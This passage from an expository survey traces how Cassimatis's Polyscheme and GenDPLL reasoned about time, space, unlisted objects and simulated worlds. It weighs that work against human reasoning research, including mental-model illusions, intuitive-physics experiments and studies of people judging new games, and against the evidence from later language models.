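GenDPLL's running time stayed constant because extra moments did not give it more possibilities to consider. The gain came from a better way of stating the problem, one that the other solvers could not accept. A planner that treated time as a third dimension might also have done well on these grids. Cassimatis ruled such planners out because he wanted a system that could handle other kinds of constraints, but the test itself was about finding paths.

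Space causes a similar problem. A 100×100 grid has 10,000 points, and if all we know about two objects is that they are within 10 cells of each other, millions of arrangements are possible. In *Integrating Constraint Satisfaction and Spatial Reasoning*, Kurup and Cassimatis (2010) combined a DPLL-style search with diagrams. Their solver, DPLL-S, tracks the region where each object could be. Suppose B and C are at most 10 units apart, and A is over 70 units from B. A and C must then be more than 60 units apart. The diagram module can rule out "A is near C" at once, whereas an ordinary solver might have to search through millions of arrangements. Constraints can also combine spatial and non-spatial conditions, as in the rule that a dog on a leash is near the person holding it. *Quantitative Spatial Reasoning for General Intelligence* (Kurup and Cassimatis, 2010) describes DPLL-S as a complete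 solver, so it can still prove that no solution exists when it uses diagrams.

Critics had complained that researchers tested diagram-based systems only on problems that suited those systems, so the group generated its test problems at random. DPLL-S was much faster than MiniMaxSAT on large grids but slower on small ones. It also slowed down when "near" covered a greater distance, because more arrangements then fit each constraint. By 2010, satisfiability modulo theories solvers, which joined a SAT solver to specialized reasoners for arithmetic and other subjects, were well developed and were closer rivals to DPLL-S than MiniMaxSAT was. A comparison with one of them would have shown more clearly what Polyscheme itself contributed.

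In both tests, the gains came from combining a general search with specialized methods for reasoning about time or space. This fits the cognitive substrate hypothesis well, since time and space were on Cassimatis's list from the start. But it counts against the hope that simulating alternate worlds could make the rest of the list much shorter, because DPLL already simulates worlds, and it became slow on these problems without a specialist to rule out irrelevant ones.

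Cassimatis acknowledged that Polyscheme does considerably more computing for each state it explores, so it is faster only when its specialists rule out enough states to make up for this. It also does not move problems into an easier complexity class. He compared it with clause learning, which made many more problems solvable in practice without making SAT any easier in theory. The gains were also specific to time and space, and he left it to future research whether they would extend to the other domains that people seem to think about in those terms.

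The group also built systems for robotics and information retrieval, which Cassimatis, Bignoli and colleagues (2010) offered as evidence for their approach in *An Architecture for Adaptive Algorithmic Hybrids*. The retrieval system answered queries by proving theorems over relational databases, neural networks, rules and geographic coordinates. Its answers were provably correct and complete as long as each module met certain conditions. The retrieval system is better evidence of breadth than the speed tests, although database queries cover far fewer things than people reason about.

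### Every mammal has a mother

GenDPLL could also reason about objects that nobody had listed in advance. Ordinary SAT solvers cannot, and even LazySAT needs a complete list of objects before it starts. In 2009, Murugesan and Cassimatis, in *Parsing PCFG within a General Probabilistic Inference Framework*, explained the difficulty with this formula:

Mammal(a) ∧ ∀x (Mammal(x) → Mammal(mother(x)))

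It states that a is a mammal and that every mammal's mother is a mammal. So a has a mother, who also has a mother, and so on. If no mammal can be its own ancestor, this chain never ends, and no program can write out such a world in full. Infinitely many different worlds may also satisfy a theory, and a search through all of them would never finish.

GenDPLL introduces a new object only when a rule requires one. It also uses branch-and-bound search, which keeps the best solution found so far and drops any partial solution whose cost already exceeds it. Murugesan and Cassimatis report a proof that GenDPLL finds the relevant finite part of a solution for certain theories with "increasing cost", in which adding to a solution can only raise its cost.

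Grammar is their main example. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule for expanding a phrase has a probability, and the probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, so parses become less likely as they grow longer. Suppose the search has found a parse with probability 0.1, and another, unfinished parse has already used a rule of probability 0.25 twice. The unfinished parse can have a probability of at most 0.0625, so the search can drop it. GenDPLL can therefore find the most probable parse even when the grammar allows infinitely many.

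The guarantee holds only if the cost keeps rising. If two rules turn one kind of phrase into another and back, the tree can grow forever, and if both rules have probability 1, that growth adds nothing to the cost. Likewise, in the mammal example, the search is guaranteed to stop supposing ancestors only if each one adds to the cost.

Because GenDPLL accepts other constraints alongside a grammar, Murugesan and Cassimatis could now describe how world knowledge would help a parser, which their 2006 paper had left for later. In "The bug needs a battery", the most common sense of "bug" is an insect, followed by a system error and then a listening device. The background knowledge includes a rule that only inorganic things need batteries. Insects are organic, and errors are abstract and so not physical. Both readings lead to a contradiction, leaving only the listening device. The example shows how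 grammar and knowledge can interact during a parse, but someone had to write the rule about batteries, and the rule is false for a patient with a pacemaker.

### Expressing "not", "if", "some" and "every"

People also introduce unlisted objects in imagination. Someone who hears a gunshot may picture a bullet flying through the air. Uchida, Cassimatis and Scally used this example in *Perceptual simulations can be as expressive as first-order logic* (2012), where they took up another objection to simulation theory. The objection is that we usually picture particular things in particular arrangements, but much of what we know doesn't take that form. It is hard to picture a dog not being in the garden, or to picture all dogs.

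Their answer was that such sentences are assertions about simulations. A simulation has an assumption and a result, and a person can compare it with reality. Applied to a dog named Rex, the idea works roughly like this:

| Sentence | What it asserts about simulations |
|---|---|
| Rex is not in the garden. | A simulation of Rex in the garden does not match reality. |
| If Rex is hungry, he barks. | When a simulation assumes that Rex is hungry, the result is that he barks. |
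| There is a bullet. | A simulation that assumes nothing has a result containing a new object, which is a bullet. |
| Every dog barks. | When a simulation assumes that some new object is a dog, the result is that it barks. |

These are negation, the conditional, and the existential and universal quantifiers, from which one can build the rest of first-order logic. The forms can also be combined, as in "Every mammal has a mother", which means that when a new mammal is assumed in a simulation, the result contains another new object that is its mother. Representing this doesn't require picturing every mammal or an endless line of ancestors.

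Some of these translations need extra conditions. A person in the kitchen cannot see Rex in the garden, but that doesn't mean Rex is not there, so a mismatch counts as negation only when the person knows enough about the garden. The simulated dog in the last row must have no special features, or a simulation with a brown dog could lead to the conclusion that every dog is brown. In first-order logic, "If Rex is a cat, Paris is in Spain" is true simply because Rex is not a cat, but imagining Rex as a cat would not show us that the sentence is true.

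The link with perception also weakens as the sentences become more abstract. Uchida, Cassimatis and Scally suggest that people can represent "mammal" through things they can see, such as a female dog feeding her puppies milk. This is harder for "debt" or "prime number". They use the gunshot example to motivate simulations that introduce a new object without an assumption. Once the formal system allows such simulations, they use them without looking for a similar example each time.

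Even if all the translations work, being able to express a claim is different from being able to reason with it. Anyone who knows a little arithmetic can state that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but stating it doesn't help prove it. A mind whose simulations can express all of first-order logic faces a harder inference problem than the one DPLL solves. DPLL, like any complete SAT solver, will always reach an answer given enough time and memory, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a first-order conclusion follows from its premises.

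The 2012 paper left inference for later, including modus ponens, the step from "If Rex is hungry, he barks" and "Rex is hungry" to "Rex barks". A reasoner using simulations would take this step by noticing that the assumption is true in reality and carrying the result over to reality. Uchida, Cassimatis and Scally turned from expression to reasoning in *Characterization of reasoning in terms of perceptual simulation* (2014).

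### Keeping many worlds consistent

By this time, the group was using worlds for suppositions, other people's beliefs and general statements. In his 2014 thesis, Scally proposed a single framework for all of these, as well as for counterfactuals, uncertainty, and past and future situations. He argued that existing systems handled each separately, which made it hard to build a program that needed several of them at once. His framework treats each as a problem about worlds, and the system synchronizes information between worlds. Scally built a working version on Polyscheme and used it to draw lessons for future architectures based on worlds.

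The false-belief model is a small example of what synchronizing involves. Facts pass from the real world into Sue's world with a little less certainty, except where Sue could not have seen a change. Other tasks can use the same notion of a world, but each needs its own rules about what passes between worlds. When we ask what would have happened if Rex had stayed indoors, we keep most of what we know but drop the fact that his paws are muddy. When we remember what we used to believe, we have to keep the beliefs we now know were mistaken. When we reach a conclusion about an arbitrary dog, it has to carry over to every real dog.

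Links also reduce copying, because a linked world needs to record only where it differs from the world it came from. Bello and colleagues had objected to Bayesian models of other minds because a belief about a belief about a belief would require copying the whole network each time. Links save a lot of copying when Sue is wrong about one cookie, but less when two people disagree about nearly everything.

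## Evidence from people and from later AI, 2010–2026

The 2009 paper left open whether people reason by simulating worlds. One good way to find out is to look at their mistakes. DPLL never gives a wrong answer if it has enough time and memory. If people reasoned the way DPLL does, they would make mistakes mainly on long problems, but they also make mistakes on some very short ones.

### The ace that cannot be there

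The nearest rival to the simulation account is the theory of mental models, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird has developed over several decades. His *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) also treats reasoning as a kind of simulation that draws on everything we know. In his theory, people who hear a description build a model of each possibility it allows and accept a conclusion if it holds in all the models.

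As far as possible, a model has the same structure as the thing it represents. Suppose we learn that A is left of B, which is left of C, and that D is in front of A and E is in front of C. Anyone who imagines this layout can see that D is left of E. Someone using formal rules would first need to work out that A is left of C. If E is in front of B instead, they can skip that step and should find the problem easier, but experiments have found no reliable difference.

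All this is close to Polyscheme. The two accounts differ over what goes into a model. According to Johnson-Laird's "principle of truth", people save memory by representing what is true in each possibility and leaving out what is false. This can lead them astray, as in a problem where only one of three statements about a hand of cards is true:

- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
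- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, 95% of participants said that the hand could contain an ace. It could not, because an ace would make the first two statements both true, and only one statement can be true. Across a set of such problems, people gave the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 91% on control problems, where leaving out what is false still leads to the right answer.

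DPLL would solve the ace problem with one supposition and an immediate contradiction, so a shortage of time or memory doesn't explain the error. People seem to take the first statement to allow a king, an ace or both. They don't seem to consider that if it is true, the second is false, which rules out the ace. DPLL works only if every constraint applies inside a supposed world, and here people drop one. A Polyscheme model could make the same mistake if its specialists left the false statements out of each world, but the 2009 argument gives no reason to expect this.

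Johnson-Laird discovered these illusions by accident while debugging a program based on his theory. The program judged an inference invalid that seemed obviously correct to him. He looked for a bug but couldn't find one, then checked the inference by hand and found that the program was right. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), in *Illusory inferences*, then gave 16 Princeton students two problems of this kind, and all 16 drew the predicted invalid conclusion both times. They were about as confident in these answers as in their answers to the two control problems, which 88% and 100% of them got right. Those illusions depend on the meaning of "if", which psychologists dispute, so the ace problem is better evidence. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* describes other illusions that researchers have found in reasoning about causes, spatial relations and obligations.

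Some people reason much as DPLL does. In another of Johnson-Laird's examples, a box contains a blue marble or a brown one, but not both, and a brown marble or a white one, but not both. It contains a white marble if and only if it contains a red one. Does it follow that if there is a blue marble, there is a red one? One participant, thinking aloud, assumed a blue marble and no red one. That meant no white marble, and therefore a brown one, which ruled out the blue one. Only a few participants argued like this. The most common strategy was to draw a diagram of the possibilities.

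Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, attribute the illusions to quick, intuitive models and hold that slower deliberation can restore the missing cases. DPLL may therefore fairly describe careful reasoning about small problems, but it is less plausible for large ones because people have trouble with more than three models at once. In one study, Princeton students were asked what followed from two statements about who was in which city. They were right about 75% of the time when the statements allowed two possibilities, and less than 30% when they allowed five. Among members of the public, accuracy fell from just over 20% to less than 5%.

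Johnson-Laird's evidence about mental pictures is more awkward for an argument based on perception. People reason more slowly about relations that are easy to picture, such as "dirtier than", than about spatial ones such as "in front of" or abstract ones such as "smarter than". Brain scans showed extra activity in the visual cortex for the picturable relations. Johnson-Laird attributes the slowdown to irrelevant detail in the picture. The 2009 argument is compatible with these findings, since completing a pattern need not involve a vivid image, but the vividness of imagination can't be used as evidence for the argument.

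### An eel, a pendulum and a cannonball

Physical events ought to be the best case for simulation, and sometimes it clearly helps. In a study by Daniel Schwartz, people considered a narrow glass and a wide glass of the same height, filled to the same level, and had to say which one must tilt further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. (It is the narrow one.)

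In the 2010s many psychologists adopted a stronger view, that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. A physics engine takes a complete description of a scene, calculates what the scene will be a moment later, and repeats. To estimate a probability, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting points. This model fits people's judgments about whether a tower of blocks will fall.

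Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, objected that such simulation is both too weak and too strong to explain how people reason about physical things. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) extended the argument in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*. Simulation is too weak because people easily draw conclusions that a physics engine would struggle to reach. Everyone knows that an eel in a closed tank will still be there in an hour. To reach that conclusion, a physics engine would need a model of how eels swim and would have to simulate a great many routes. The rule that things in closed containers stay there gives the answer at once.

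The claim is too strong because people make mistakes that a correct engine would not. When somebody cuts the string of a swinging pendulum, people are bad at drawing the path of the weight but good at placing a bucket to catch it, although the physics is the same. Experience doesn't always help. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, knew that her own weight belt left her only just buoyant, yet she once slipped off a boat with three people's belts and sank straight to the bottom of the harbor.

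*Conjunction-Fallacy Errors in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Davis and two other colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which sixty people watched clips of a sphere dropping toward a hole in a field of grass while a cannonball flew toward it. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the sphere and cannonball could meet. Eight scenes appeared twice, with other scenes in between. At one showing, participants estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and at the other, how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

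The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first can happen. But participants gave it an average probability of 44.69%, compared with 37.40% for the sphere landing on the grass, and 72% of them made this error on average. Someone who imagined the scene 100 times and counted the results could not get this answer, because every run with a hit followed by a landing on the grass also counts as a landing on the grass. If they used new runs for each question, chance might occasionally reverse the order, but not consistently.

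The error also appeared in a second experiment, with 180 people and several wordings, and in a third with different scenes. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new setups but not in others. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reported that people also lost track of which object was which and often put physical events in the wrong order.

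Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people may simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people may leave it out. Suppose the sphere is over the hole and the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The sphere has a 90% chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who simulates the whole scene would estimate a 74% chance of the grass and a 72% chance of a hit followed by the grass. Someone who leaves out the cannonball would estimate a 10% chance of the grass. If half the participants leave it out, the average estimate for the grass falls to 42%, while the average for a hit followed by the grass stays at 72%.

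To test this, Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 scenes and fitted one number, the chance that people include the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Their model also predicts a smaller error when the sphere starts over the grass, because it would then probably land there anyway. They report an excellent fit. However, they took the chances of a hit, and of landing on the grass with and without one, from participants' own ratings. The result therefore shows that people leave something out, but not that they simulate the rest, because someone who relied on rules of thumb and forgot the cannonball would make the same error.

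This is much like the ace problem. In both cases, people give a reasonable answer about an incomplete situation.

Several of Davis and colleagues' objections apply only to physics engines and miss Polyscheme, whose worlds can be sketchy.

| Objection | Detailed physics engine | Polyscheme |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a complete starting scene. | Applies | Does not apply, since propositions can stay unknown |
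| A simple rule would be quicker. | Applies | Does not apply, since a specialist can hold rules |
| It has to move every object forward together. | Applies | Does not apply, since it considers one proposition at a time |
| Something has to choose which details matter. | Applies | Applies, since the focus manager has to choose |
| People make systematic errors. | Applies | Applies, unless the model explains what people leave out |

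On the third point, some evidence supports Polyscheme. Mary Hegarty found that people work out how a system of pulleys will move by following the chain of causes one interaction at a time, which fits Polyscheme's single focus of attention. Polyscheme can also reason about an imagined world while keeping track of the real one, and people seem to do this quickly. According to the review *Imaginative Thought*, someone who hears "if there had been roses in the shop then there would have been lilies" soon thinks of both the roses and lilies and the fact that there were none.

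The last two objections are harder to answer. Polyscheme could easily overlook the cannonball, because a proposition that never comes into focus affects nothing. But without a theory of what people attend to, it could fit almost any error after the fact. It avoids the other objections by using rules for much of its reasoning. Davis and colleagues conclude that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system with many other processes. Polyscheme is such a system, and all of it counts as simulation only because Cassimatis uses the word so broadly.

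### Judging a game before playing it

More recent work supports the idea that people simulate, but suggests that they simulate very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 121 board games like tic-tac-toe, nearly all new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player.

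The model that best matched their answers plays a few games against itself. On each turn it looks only one move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances its own plans and blocks its opponent's. It then chooses partly at random, with better moves more likely. This model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgments across games, close to the limit of about 82% set by noise in those judgments. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65%, and one that moved entirely at random for 47%. Without randomness in its choices, the best model accounted for only 53%. Gibbs sampling also fails if it always picks the likelier option.

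The spread of people's answers suggested that each person imagined about five to seven games. For someone who imagines six games, the standard error on an even chance is about 20 percentage points, so an individual's estimate may be far off even when the average over many people is good. People's judgments tracked the result of perfect play reasonably well for the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could calculate it.

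The same simulated games also helped to explain how much fun people expected a game to be, since they indicate how long the game lasts, how evenly matched it is, and how much thinking helps. When 302 other people played, the shallow model best explained their moves in 37 of 41 games. It did worse on games where completing a line means losing, and toward the end of a game the deeper models did about as well.

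Collins and colleagues provide good evidence for the half of the 2009 argument that concerns sampling. Their evidence for the DPLL half is weaker, because looking one move ahead is far from ruling out every alternative, though people don't need a proof to judge whether a game sounds fair. They also infer the process mostly from people's answers. Davis and Marcus had criticized research on physics engines for this, since different processes can give the same answers. They preferred older studies that also recorded where people looked and how long they took.

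### One network for many jobs

Cassimatis also made a claim about how to build machines, and the evidence on that claim has changed far more since 2006. That year, he gave two reasons to doubt that machines could learn the many algorithms that intelligence seems to need. First, most learning methods worked within one kind of program. Adjusting the connections of a neural network, for example, only produces another neural network. Second, methods that combined several learners learned only which existing algorithm should handle a task and did not create new ones. He concluded that the methods available then could not solve the problem by themselves.

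The first point is still true of the large language models of 2026, but it matters much less than he expected, because one large network can learn many different jobs. It can parse a sentence, guess what the speaker wants and plan a reply, and these processes can influence one another because they happen in the same network.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument that frontier language models already show general intelligence. It sets out three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic published in October 2026 looks like an example of the third. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core without human help, so a general-purpose learner has improved the theory of the problem that DPLL was designed to solve.

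In one respect this supports the cognitive substrate hypothesis. One mechanism serves domains that have little in common, and a trained model often needs only a written instruction to take on a new task, which fits the hypothesis's prediction that adaptation should be easy. Training also produces connections between domains, which Cassimatis had to work out by hand for grammar and physics.

But only the recipe for training a language model is small. The trained network contains billions of numbers, adjusted using more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Cassimatis had hoped to avoid such large stores of knowledge, and he expected researchers to build the reasoners for time, space, cause and belief themselves. Nobody designed such reasoners into these models, and whether training produces anything like them and reuses them elsewhere is still an open question.

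In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a smaller network of the same general type on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal in that position. This comes close to simulation in Polyscheme's sense because the network handled a supposed position with the mechanism it normally used for real ones, although the researchers had to supply the supposed position.

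Such internal worlds can be unreliable. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that could not exist, and it performed poorly when detours were required.

Leading language models also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. They often suppose something, reach a contradiction and go back to try something else, much as DPLL does. That fits the first premise of the 2009 argument, that powerful reasoning can work by simulating alternatives. It does not support the second premise, about perception, because a model can learn to reason like this from text alone.
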